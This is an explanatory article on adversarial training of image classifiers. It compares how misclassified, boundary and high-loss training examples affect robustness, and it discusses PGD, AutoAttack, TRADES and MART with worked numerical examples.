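# Unequal influence of training examples in adversarial training: misclassified, boundary and high-loss examples

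## What are adversarial training and its misclassified, boundary and high-loss examples?

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning classifier to resist inputs altered to fool it. During training, an attack algorithm slightly changes each example to increase the model's error, and the model learns from the changed version with the original label. Most research on the method concerns image classifiers.

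Some training examples matter more than others. Withholding the attack from one group of images can ruin the model's robustness, while withholding it from another group does little harm or even helps. Researchers have mostly looked for the important examples among images the model gets wrong before any attack, images close to the boundary between two classes, and images whose loss stays high throughout training. They disagree about which of these groups matters and whether training should emphasise, soften or drop such examples.

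### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which showed that an imperceptible, carefully chosen change to a test image can arbitrarily change a network's prediction. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the idea with a panda: a network labels the photograph correctly, then gives a wrong answer for a second picture that a person cannot tell from the first. In symbols, if $x$ is an image, $y$ its true label and $p_k(x)$ the probability the model gives to class $k$, an adversarial example is an input $x+\delta$ with

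$$\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \arg\max_k p_k(x+\delta) \neq y .$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is called the perturbation budget. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. On this dataset, researchers usually set $\varepsilon$ to 8/255 and measure $\delta$ by its largest absolute entry (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by at most 8.

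Training on such inputs is nearly as old an idea as the inputs themselves. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) credits earlier work with the finding that it can regularise a model, and adds that the search for each altered input was then too expensive to be practical. The formulation that later papers build on comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the task as one problem inside another:

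$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ is the data distribution and $L$ is the loss, normally the cross-entropy $-\ln p_y$, which grows as the probability $p_y$ of the true class falls. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most for fixed parameters. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the parameters to lower this worst-case loss. In practice the two alternate. The attack perturbs a small batch of images, the training takes one gradient step on the perturbed batch, and the attack on the next batch uses the updated model.

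No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One step of PGD is

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient shows which direction to move each pixel value to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, $\alpha$ sets the length of the step, and the projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ pulls the result back inside the budget around the original image. For example, if a pixel value starts at 100, with a step of 2 and a budget of 8, and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The projection then holds it at 108 for any remaining steps. Training commonly uses ten steps from a slightly randomised start.

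Mądry and colleagues found some support for this approximation when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find perturbations with much higher loss.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specific attack. Another attack may succeed where that one failed, so this figure depends on the attack used and is an upper limit on the model's real robustness.

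Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced the failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy as the loss to maximize. When a model gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. In this form of gradient masking, PGD has no direction to follow, so the model looks robust even though it may resist perturbations no better than before.

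Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, one maximizing cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. Robust accuracy fell only from 47.04% to 44.04% for the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, but from 66.9% to 26.93% for another defence. A gain of a point or two under PGD alone is therefore weak evidence that a particular way of treating examples improves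 robustness.

Robust accuracy can also mislead because it depends on when in training it is measured. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked the robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) on test images throughout training. This error reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. As training continued, the loss on the attacked training images kept falling, but the robust test error rose to 51.4%. They named this robust overfitting. It appeared on all four datasets they tried, and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the robust error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Ordinary training of deep networks rarely shows this pattern, and a later line of work attributes it to the high-loss examples.

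Because of this result, papers on adversarial training now often report robust accuracy for both the best checkpoint (the saved copy of the model with the highest robust accuracy) and the last. The best figure shows how robust a method can make a model, and the gap between the two shows how much robustness is lost to overfitting. A method that raises only the last figure offers no more than early stopping does. Rice and colleagues showed that early stopping can change how methods compare. With the same network and the same 20-step attack, plain PGD training stopped at its best checkpoint had a robust error of 42.3%, slightly below the 43.4% then on record for TRADES, a newer method regarded as a substantial advance. Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score leaks information from the test set, but they found that the effect can be small. When they chose the checkpoint using 1,000 held-back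 training images instead, a smaller network had a robust error of 46.9%, against 46.7% when they chose it on the test set.

### The TRADES loss

TRADES still matters here, since many methods for treating examples unequally start from its loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began from an identity:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}} .$$

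The robust error is the natural error, meaning the share of inputs the model gets wrong as they stand, plus the boundary error, meaning the share it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary. An attack can succeed in no other way. Neither share has a useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replaced both with smooth losses:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x), f(x')\big)\Big],$$

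where $f(x)$ is the model's vector of class probabilities. The first term asks for the right answer on the clean image. The second asks for the same answer on the clean image $x$ and the attacked image $x'$, and the factor $1/\lambda$ sets how much that stability counts. In tests with ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10, raising $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 lifted robust accuracy from 26.53% to 50.64% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%.

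The second term does not include the true label. If the model already misclassifies an image, that term encourages it to keep the wrong answer when the image is perturbed, which is one reason misclassified examples were later treated separately.

### Misclassified, boundary and guarded examples

The two parts of the robust error have a counterpart in the training set. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *BulletTrain*, wanted to make adversarial training cheaper, since an attack of $N$ steps multiplies the cost of training roughly by $N$. They proposed to spend the steps only where they help, and for that they divided the examples by the model's answer on the clean image $x$ and on the attacked image $x'$:

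- outlier examples: the model is wrong on $x$;
- boundary examples: the model is right on $x$ and wrong on $x'$;
- robust examples: the model is right on both.

Other papers call the outliers "misclassified" and the robust examples "guarded". Those names are clearer, because an outlier in this sense need not be unusual, and "robust" usually describes models, not examples.

The table illustrates this division with three invented images and three possible classes. It lists the probability of the true class first, then that of the strongest wrong class on the clean image, then that of the remaining class. The attack has ten steps.

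| | Image A (guarded) | Image B (boundary) | Image C (misclassified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean probabilities | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.35, 0.15 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 |
| Attacked probabilities | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.65, 0.15 | 0.05, 0.85, 0.10 |
| Clean cross-entropy | 0.105 | 0.693 | 1.609 |
| Attacked cross-entropy | 0.357 | 1.609 | 2.996 |
| Clean probability margin | 0.85 | 0.15 | −0.40 |
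| Attacked probability margin | 0.50 | −0.45 | −0.80 |
| Steps for which it stays correct | 10 | 3 | 0 |

The cross-entropy uses only the true class, so clean image B has a loss of $-\ln 0.50 = 0.693$. The probability margin also takes account of the strongest rival. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, define it as

$$\mathrm{PM}(x,y) = p_y(x) - \max_{j\neq y} p_j(x).$$

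Image B's margin is 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15 before the attack and 0.20 − 0.65 = −0.45 after it. An image with a large positive margin is safe, one with a small positive margin is near the boundary, and one with a negative margin is misclassified.

The attack raises cross-entropy most for image C (by 1.386, against 0.916 for B) but lowers the margin most for image B (by 0.60, against 0.40 for C). A training method that emphasises the images the attack damages most will therefore favour C if it measures damage by cross-entropy and B if it uses the margin.

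### How close is close to the boundary?

Hua and colleagues count an image as a boundary example if the full attack flips the model's prediction. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), which introduced the weighting method GAIRAT, instead grades each image's distance from the boundary by the number of PGD steps, $\kappa$, needed to make the model misclassify it. Image C has $\kappa = 0$, image B has 3, and image A gets the maximum of 10 because the attack never succeeds.

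The step count is easy to obtain but crude. With ten steps it can take only eleven values, and it depends on the path the attack takes. Wang and colleagues found an image that survived all 50 steps of ordinary PGD, which would make it thoroughly guarded, but a variant with momentum and a better choice of step size fooled the model on the 15th step. The probability margin varies continuously and needs no step count. However, *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) points out that using a gap in probability to approximate distance in the input relies on the network behaving almost linearly near the boundary.

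*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a much narrower definition. It counts an image as a boundary example only if the model classifies it correctly but an attack with a tenth of the usual budget, 0.8/255, changes the prediction. Image B, a boundary example in *BulletTrain*, very probably doesn't meet this definition. When attacked in steps of 2/255, it is still classified correctly at a perturbation of 4/255, five times the smaller budget. So when two papers reach opposite conclusions about boundary examples, they may be describing largely different images.

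### High-loss examples

Sorting by loss looks at the whole of training instead of one moment. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, average an example's loss under attack over all epochs, written $\overline{L}(x)$, and then rank it within the training set:

$$d(x) = P\big(\overline{L}(x) < \overline{L}(\tilde{x})\big) + \tfrac12 P\big(\overline{L}(x) = \overline{L}(\tilde{x})\big),$$

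with $\tilde{x}$ drawn at random from the same set. The score is near 0 for the hardest examples and near 1 for the easiest. If images A, B and C were the whole training set and kept the attacked losses in the table, C would score 0.17, B 0.50 and A 0.83. Liu and colleagues cut the CIFAR-10 training set into ten groups by this score. When they looked at the images, the easiest ones in a class closely resembled each other, while the hardest were far more varied and included some that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, use a simpler tally, which adds 1 for every time during training that the model gets the example wrong.

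An image that behaves like C for most of training will be among the hard examples under either score. An image that behaves like B may be too, because B's attacked loss of 1.609 equals C's clean loss, and counting errors on attacked images does not distinguish B from C. An image that the model misclassifies in the first few epochs but handles easily from then on never becomes a hard example.

The mismatch is greatest at the end of a training run. Lee and colleagues found that a model trained on all of CIFAR-10 can correctly classify up to 100% of the 5,000 hardest training images under attack. Those images then count as guarded examples based on the model's current predictions, even though their training history makes them the hardest in the set.

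### Shifting membership and the direction of influence

Because these groups are defined by the model's current answers, examples can move between them during training. Hua and colleagues found that a misclassified example can become a boundary example as robustness improves, and that a guarded example can return to the boundary or misclassified group when the model improves elsewhere. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they saw the guarded share grow and the misclassified share shrink from epoch to epoch. The shares also depend on the training method. On CIFAR-10, they estimated average shares over training of 28% boundary, 54% guarded and 18% misclassified with TRADES, and 30%, 43% and 26% with MART, which gives misclassified examples extra regularisation.

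Liu and colleagues, by contrast, treat difficulty as a property of the image under a given type of attack, because they found that the architecture and the length of training barely change it. Computing their score requires a finished training run. "The misclassified examples" in one experiment can therefore be a new selection in every batch, while "the hard examples" in another are a fixed list of images.

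Hua and colleagues used fresh selections to test whether the groups contribute equally. They first trained a small network on MNIST with a seven-step attack, which gave a baseline robust accuracy of 90.6%. They then left one group at a time unperturbed and varied the number of attack steps for the other two. With the boundary examples unperturbed, robust accuracy never exceeded 40%. With the guarded examples unperturbed, it reached 89.2% in the best setting, and with the misclassified examples unperturbed, the best result was about one point above the baseline. The small differences are weak evidence because MNIST is an easy dataset and these are the best of many settings, but neither reason is likely to explain a drop of 50 points.

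Boundary examples in that experiment have a large, helpful influence, but a group of examples can also have a harmful one. When Lee and colleagues removed the 10,000 easiest images from the CIFAR-10 training set, a fifth of the data, robust accuracy fell from 51.80% to 49.71%. When they removed the 10,000 hardest instead, it rose to 53.36%. Finding that a group strongly affects the finished model therefore does not settle whether training should give that group more or less weight.

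## What happens when misclassified examples are left unperturbed?

On MNIST, Hua and colleagues could leave misclassified images unperturbed without losing robustness. But in an earlier experiment on CIFAR-10, reported in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) left a fixed group of misclassified images unperturbed throughout training, and robust accuracy fell sharply. Robust accuracy hardly changed when they did the same to an equally large group of correctly classified images.

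### The 13% experiment

Wang and colleagues first trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training, using ten PGD steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. The network classified 87% of the unaltered training images correctly. The other 13%, about 6,500 images, became the misclassified subset. For comparison, they picked an equal number of correctly classified images. They then retrained the same network several times, each time changing how they treated one subset and attacking all the other images as before. They measured robust accuracy on the test set using PGD-20 with steps of 0.8/255.

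They tried three treatments:

- No perturbation: the network trains on the clean images in the subset.
- A weak attack: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces PGD. It takes one step as long as the whole budget, so a pixel value of 100 jumps straight to 108 or 92. Because it uses the gradient only at the starting point, it can miss perturbations that PGD finds.
- An extra loss term: the ten-step attack stays, but the loss gains a penalty for the difference between the network's predictions on the clean image $x$ and the attacked image $x'$.

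The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big) = \sum_k p_k(x)\,\ln\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x')},$$

which is zero when the two predictions agree and grows as they move apart. For image C in the earlier table it is 0.20 ln(0.20/0.05) + 0.60 ln(0.60/0.85) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.10), or about 0.21. TRADES has the same kind of term, but here the cross-entropy is on the attacked image, not the clean one.

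| Treatment of the subset | Applied to misclassified images | Applied to correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | Robust accuracy drops drastically | Drops slightly |
| One-step attack | Barely changes | Tends to fall |
| Ten-step attack plus KL term | Rises significantly | Rises, but by less |

Wang and colleagues published these results as curves over 100 epochs and did not state the final values, so the table can give only the direction and approximate size of each effect.

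Misclassified images therefore seem to need some perturbation, but it does not have to be well optimized. Wang and colleagues concluded that for these images the choice of loss matters more than the choice of attack, provided the attack is at least moderately strong. A plausible reason is that most perturbations of a misclassified image leave it misclassified, whereas an attack on a correctly classified image has to find the perturbations that change the answer, and a single step may miss them.

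The benefit of the KL term is harder to explain because, as in TRADES, it encourages the network to repeat its mistake on the attacked version of a misclassified image. In this experiment, the cross-entropy on the attacked image still pulls the prediction towards the true class, and the KL term may help by steadying the prediction in the meantime. Wang and colleagues built their training method, MART, around this result. *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (Dong, 2023), by contrast, calls such alignment between misclassified examples "unnecessary, or even harmful". The KL term also helped when applied to the correctly classified subset, so at least part of its benefit does not depend on misclassification.

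### Two problems with the comparison

The drastic drop could come from either of two changes, because leaving a misclassified image clean removes its attacked version from training and makes the network fit the clean version instead. Removing the attacked versions would lower robustness if the network learns much of its robustness from them. Fitting the clean versions could also lower it, because a network can fit a clean image through features that a small perturbation destroys, and relying on those features may make it less robust on other images too.

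Clean images also differ greatly in how strongly they influence training. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the network's raw score for the true class is $p_y - 1$. This is −0.10 for the clean version of image A, which is guarded, and −0.80, eight times as large, for the clean version of image C, which is misclassified. Leaving A clean therefore has little effect either way, while leaving C clean strongly pushes the network to fit C, whether or not that fit is robust.

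Deleting the 6,500 images would have separated the two explanations, but Wang and colleagues report no such run. In the nearest evidence, Lee and colleagues found that robust accuracy rises when the hardest images are removed. If that also holds for the misclassified 13%, training on the attacked versions helped little, and most of the damage came from training on the clean ones. But the two groups of images are not the same, because Lee and colleagues counted errors over the course of training, while Wang and colleagues took the mistakes of one finished network.

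The other problem is that the comparison group matches the misclassified images in size but not in difficulty. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they chose the correctly classified images. If they chose them at random, most were probably guarded, since guarded images made up 59% to 66% of correctly classified ones in Hua and colleagues' average estimates for CIFAR-10, depending on the training method. The experiment therefore compares images the network misclassifies with images that mostly stay correctly classified under attack. It can't show whether misclassification itself matters or whether any equally difficult group would have produced the same drop. A group of boundary examples would have been a more demanding control.

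The evidence is also limited to one small network and one attack, with a single curve for each setting. PGD-20 is weaker than AutoAttack, which matters little for a drastic drop but more for the smaller differences in the table.

### Is removing examples harmless?

Wang and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work that, by their account, found that removing a small proportion of training examples does not reduce robustness. They concluded that this seems true of correctly classified examples but not of misclassified ones. However, their own experiment did not remove any examples, and the work they cite did not test small removals.

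In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 1,000, 3,000, 9,000 and 27,000 images and on the full training set. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, robust accuracy stopped improving at 27,000, so more than half of the images were dispensable. On CIFAR-10 it was still rising at the full 50,000. Their smallest cut to CIFAR-10 left out 46% of the images, so it does not show what happens when 13% are missing. The claim that removal is harmless is therefore based on MNIST, whereas Wang and colleagues used CIFAR-10.

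The main finding of Ding and colleagues is a reason not to move so freely between the two datasets. They showed that the robustness a network can reach depends heavily on how pixel values are distributed, even when the pictures still show the same things. Their theoretical argument starts with random images whose $d$ values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose the class depends only on whether the first value exceeds ½. A perfect classifier exists, and an attack succeeds only when that value lies within $\varepsilon$ of ½, so the robust error is $2\varepsilon$. Now suppose the class depends on whether the average of all the values exceeds ½. A perfect classifier exists here too, but the attack can shift every value by $\varepsilon$, and the averages of random images crowd closely around ½. The robust error is then at least

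$$1 - \frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 3,072 input values, as in a CIFAR-10 image, and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the robust error is about 6% for the first-value rule and at least 91% for the average rule. Both rules have 100% clean accuracy.

They found a similar contrast with real images. They increased the saturation of CIFAR-10 by moving each pixel value $x$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, towards the nearer end of its range:

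$$\hat{x} = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p} + \tfrac12 .$$

At $p=2$ the images are unchanged. At $p=16$ a pixel value of 0.75 becomes 0.96, and the images look harsh but remain recognisable. On these images, clean accuracy under ordinary training fell only slightly, from 95.0% to 92.9%, while robust accuracy under adversarial training rose from 43.2% to 79.4%. Blurring the strokes of MNIST digits lowered robust accuracy from 95.1% to 83.1%, while clean accuracy under ordinary training stayed at about 99%.

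Ding and colleagues found no simple cause for the differences in robustness between datasets. Images with extreme pixel values leave the attack less room, because a value cannot go below 0 or above 1, but lifting that restriction barely changed the results. Distances between classes correlated with robustness, yet datasets with equal distances still differed in robustness. Hua and colleagues' finding that misclassified MNIST images can safely be left unperturbed therefore does not refute a result on CIFAR-10, because the two datasets behave too differently under adversarial training.

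### Later tests on CIFAR-10

No one appears to have repeated the experiment exactly. The public code, *Code for ICLR2020 "Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples"*, lists training scripts for two larger networks, ResNet-18 and WideResNet, but none for the eight-layer one. Several later experiments are similar, but their results conflict.

Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*, used the same basic design, in which a fixed part of the training set stays clean throughout the run but still trains the network. They ranked images by the entropy of a non-robust network's predictions, averaged over its training, and counted the images with the most uncertain predictions as hardest. They then attacked only the hardest images, only the easiest or a random selection, gradually increasing the number attacked.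 On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18, limited perturbations to an $\ell_2$ norm (ordinary Euclidean length) of 0.5 and used AutoAttack for the final measurement.

Attacking only the easiest images, which left the hardest clean, gave clearly lower robust accuracy than attacking only the hardest. This agrees with Wang and colleagues and also held on two larger datasets. But attacking a random selection worked about as well as attacking the hardest images, even when only 5,000 of the 50,000 were attacked. Attacking half of the images gave nearly as much robustness as attacking all of them. Losch and colleagues suspect that variety among the attacked images matters more than their distance from the decision boundary.

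Their experiments also help explain why leaving correctly classified images clean does so little harm. When they attacked only cat images during training, robust accuracy on the other nine classes reached 37.8%, compared with almost zero for a network trained without any attacks. Attacking only car images gave 17.1% on the other nine. Robustness learned on some images carries over to others, so the network can become robust on images that were never attacked.

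However, entropy measures how uncertain a network is, not whether it is wrong. If a network misclassifies an image confidently, the entropy is low, and Losch and colleagues would rank the image as easy. In the earlier table, clean image C is misclassified but has a lower entropy (0.95) than clean image B (1.00), which is classified correctly. Their experiment is therefore only a partial replication, because it tests difficult images rather than misclassified ones.

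Other work on faster training supports part of the original result, that images which resist the attack can be left unperturbed. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) describes using a simple attack to find the vulnerable images, then applying adversarial training to those and ordinary training to the rest. Robustness was comparable and training was 2 to 3.5 times faster. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attacked only a quarter of each batch. When they favoured images close to the decision boundary, on either side, robust accuracy under a 40-step attack was 40.25%, against 38.02% with every image attacked and 30.23% with a random quarter. The poor result for random choice is hard to reconcile with what Losch and colleagues found. The 38.02% baseline is also low compared with the 47.55% that Wang and colleagues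 reported for standard adversarial training under PGD-20.

The strongest evidence against the drastic drop comes from methods that leave misclassified images clean. One of them, max-margin adversarial training (MMA), gives each correctly classified image its own perturbation budget and trains on misclassified images as they are. Wang and colleagues tested MMA on CIFAR-10 and measured 48.33% accuracy under PGD-20, slightly above the 47.55% for standard adversarial training. Under an attack that targets the margin between classes, MMA was slightly behind, at 45.77% against 45.98%. The individual budgets may have made up for some loss of robustness, but a drastic loss should still have been visible. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) notes that an earlier method with individual budgets, from 2019, also used the clean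 loss for misclassified images.

In *BulletTrain*, Hua and colleagues trained a large WideResNet on CIFAR-10, giving misclassified images no attack steps, guarded images two and boundary images the full ten. Under PGD-20, robust accuracy fell slightly with TRADES, from 56.61% to 56.35%, and rose with MART, from 57.39% to 58.74%. With TRADES, it also changed little under a much stronger attack of 1,000 steps with five restarts, from 54.49% to 54.41%. The MART result is especially hard to reconcile with the original interpretation. An unperturbed image has identical clean and attacked predictions, so its KL term is zero. The misclassified images therefore lost both the attack and the extra regularisation, yet robustness improved. Because the guarded images also received fewer steps, the gain can't be attributed to the treatment of misclassified images alone.

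Much of the conflict may come from how the studies choose which images to leave unperturbed. MMA and *BulletTrain* sort images by the network's current prediction, so they resume attacking an image as soon as the network classifies it correctly. Wang and colleagues used a fixed list of 6,500 images. Their retrained network saw these images clean in every epoch and probably learned to classify many of them correctly. Many would then have been boundary examples that the network never saw under attack, and Hua and colleagues lost 50 points on MNIST when they left boundary examples unperturbed. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the 6,500 images the retrained network learned to classify correctly, which would help show whether misclassified images caused the drop they found at all.

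## How does MART give misclassified examples extra regularisation?

In the 13% experiment, a KL term that made the network's predictions more stable helped most when applied to misclassified images. Wang and colleagues based Misclassification Aware adveRsarial Training (MART) on this result. MART applies the KL term to every image, but gives it more weight when the network assigns the true class a lower probability. In 2020, MART beat every method they compared it with. Most of that lead on CIFAR-10 has since disappeared under stronger attacks, and other experiments suggest that much of the original gain came from a part of the loss that isn't specific to misclassified examples.

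### Deriving the loss

Let $h(x)$ be the class the network predicts and $x'$ the attacked version of $x$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Standard adversarial training tries to reduce the number of images with $h(x') \neq y$. For misclassified images, Wang and colleagues add a stability term, which counts a further error if the attack changes the prediction:

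$$R^-(x) = \mathbb{1}\big(h(x')\neq y\big) + \mathbb{1}\big(h(x')\neq h(x)\big).$$

*Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* argues that directly reducing the standard risk may be too hard on an image that the network misclassifies even without a perturbation. The clean image is inside the perturbation budget, so the worst case is an error whatever the attack does, and the standard term stays at 1 until the network classifies the clean image correctly. Until then, only the stability term can change. The total risk is 1 if the network repeats its mistake on $x'$ and 2 if it makes a different one.

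For a correctly classified image, $h(x)=y$, so

$$\mathbb{1}\big(h(x')\neq h(x)\big) = \mathbb{1}\big(h(x')\neq y\big).$$

For correctly classified examples, the stability term would count the same error twice, so Wang and colleagues leave it out. This argument only works for counts of errors, because KL divergence and cross-entropy are different functions. In the 13% experiment, the KL term also helped correctly classified images.

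Over $n$ training images, the combined risk is

$$R_{\mathrm{misc}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\mathbb{1}\big(h(x_i')\neq y_i\big) + \mathbb{1}\big(h(x_i')\neq h(x_i)\big)\,\mathbb{1}\big(h(x_i)\neq y_i\big)\Big].$$

The last indicator applies the stability term only to misclassified images. Indicators have no useful gradient, so each needs a smooth replacement.

In place of the standard error count, MART uses a boosted cross-entropy on the attacked image:

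$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'),y\big) = -\ln p_y(x') - \ln\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x')\Big).$$

The added margin term grows with the probability of the strongest wrong class. Its gradient with respect to that class's logit (the raw score before the network converts scores to probabilities) equals the class's probability. Ordinary cross-entropy has the same gradient there, so the boosted loss, which adds the two terms, doubles it. Wang and colleagues justify the boosted loss only loosely. They argue that attacked images make the decision boundary more complicated and so require a stronger classifier, and they accept that other boosted losses could work too.

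MART replaces the stability indicator with the KL divergence between the clean and attacked predictions, and the misclassification indicator with the soft weight $1-p_y(x)$, which is large when the network gives the true class little probability on the clean image. Unlike a 0-or-1 indicator, this weight has a gradient, so training can also reduce the loss by raising $p_y(x)$, which moves the clean prediction towards the right label. This is useful because MART, unlike TRADES, has no cross-entropy term on clean images.

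The loss for one image is then

$$\ell(x,y,\theta) = \mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'),y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the regularisation. Training otherwise follows the usual alternation of attack and update, with ten PGD steps that maximise ordinary cross-entropy. Each update also needs the network's predictions on the clean images, for the KL term and the soft weight.

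MART uses the same attack for every image and doesn't keep a list of misclassified ones. It recomputes the soft weight each time an image appears, so the weight falls as the network learns to classify that image.

### The loss on three images

The table applies the loss to images A, B and C from the earlier example, with $\lambda=5$.

| | Image A (guarded) | Image B (boundary) | Image C (misclassified) |
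|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted cross-entropy | 0.58 | 2.66 | 4.89 |
| Part due to the margin term | 0.22 | 1.05 | 1.90 |
| KL divergence | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Soft weight | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Weighted KL term, times 5 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Total loss | 0.64 | 3.26 | 5.72 |

The network classifies clean image B correctly, yet B receives almost three quarters as much extra regularisation as C. B's soft weight is lower than C's, but the attack shifts B's probabilities further. The soft weight measures the network's lack of confidence in the true class, which is not quite the same as error. If a network gives the true class a probability of 0.30 and each of nine rivals less, it is right and the weight is 0.70. If it gives the true class 0.45 and one rival 0.50, it is wrong and the weight is only 0.55. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024), which still uses MART as a benchmark,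 describes it as adding a boundary error for misclassified samples. That description fits the risk MART starts from better than the loss it trains on.

The margin term adds more to the loss than the weighted KL term for all three images, and it also rises steeply from A to C. The boosted loss applies to every example but already puts extra emphasis on those the network misclassifies.

### The 2020 results

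On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues compared MART with methods including standard adversarial training and TRADES. They used PGD-20 and the CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, which runs PGD on the gap in score between the highest-scoring wrong class and the true class.

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) | CW (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.44 | 47.55 | 45.98 |
| TRADES | 82.90 | 50.25 | 48.29 |
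| MART | 83.07 | 55.57 | 54.87 |

MART's accuracy under PGD-20 was eight points higher than standard training's, and its clean accuracy was just over one point lower. On MNIST, where there was less room to improve, MART reached 96.48%, compared with 94.62% for standard training.

They also trained WideResNet-34-10, a network with 34 layers and ten times the usual width, and reported the best and last checkpoints.

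| Method | PGD-20, best (%) | PGD-20, last (%) | CW, best (%) | CW, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.68 | 49.31 | 50.73 | 48.47 |
| TRADES | 56.40 | 53.16 | 51.98 | 51.12 |
| MART | 58.56 | 57.39 | 54.58 | 54.53 |

MART lost 1.2 points under PGD-20 between its best and last checkpoints, while the other two lost more than three. Part of its advantage at the end of training therefore came from reduced robust overfitting.

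MART can also use unlabelled images. An ordinary classifier predicts their labels, and the network then trains on labelled and unlabelled images with the same MART loss, with a separate weight for the unlabelled ones. With 500,000 unlabelled images and a WideResNet-28-10, MART reached 65.04% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 63.10% for RST, which uses the TRADES loss in the same way. MART's clean accuracy was lower, at 86.30% compared with 89.70% for RST. With 100,000 unlabelled images and another WideResNet, robust accuracy was 61.88% for MART and 59.60% for RST.

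Wang and colleagues checked whether gradient masking could explain these results. They found that PGD-20 was stronger than a one-step attack, that attacks with access to the model were stronger than attacks prepared on a substitute model, and that SPSA, which needs no gradients, was no stronger than PGD. They concluded that the robustness was real.

### How much comes from misclassification awareness?

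Wang and colleagues tested which parts of the loss matter by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with parts removed or replaced, using $\lambda=6$ and PGD-20, and plotted the results as curves. Removing the soft weight lowered robust accuracy throughout training. Removing the KL term as well led to overfitting after about epoch 80. Replacing the boosted cross-entropy with the ordinary one also lowered robust accuracy throughout. *A3T* (2022), which proposes a rival treatment of misclassified examples, puts that drop at about three points. When Wang and colleagues computed the boosted loss on clean images instead of attacked ones, the network overfitted badly late in training.

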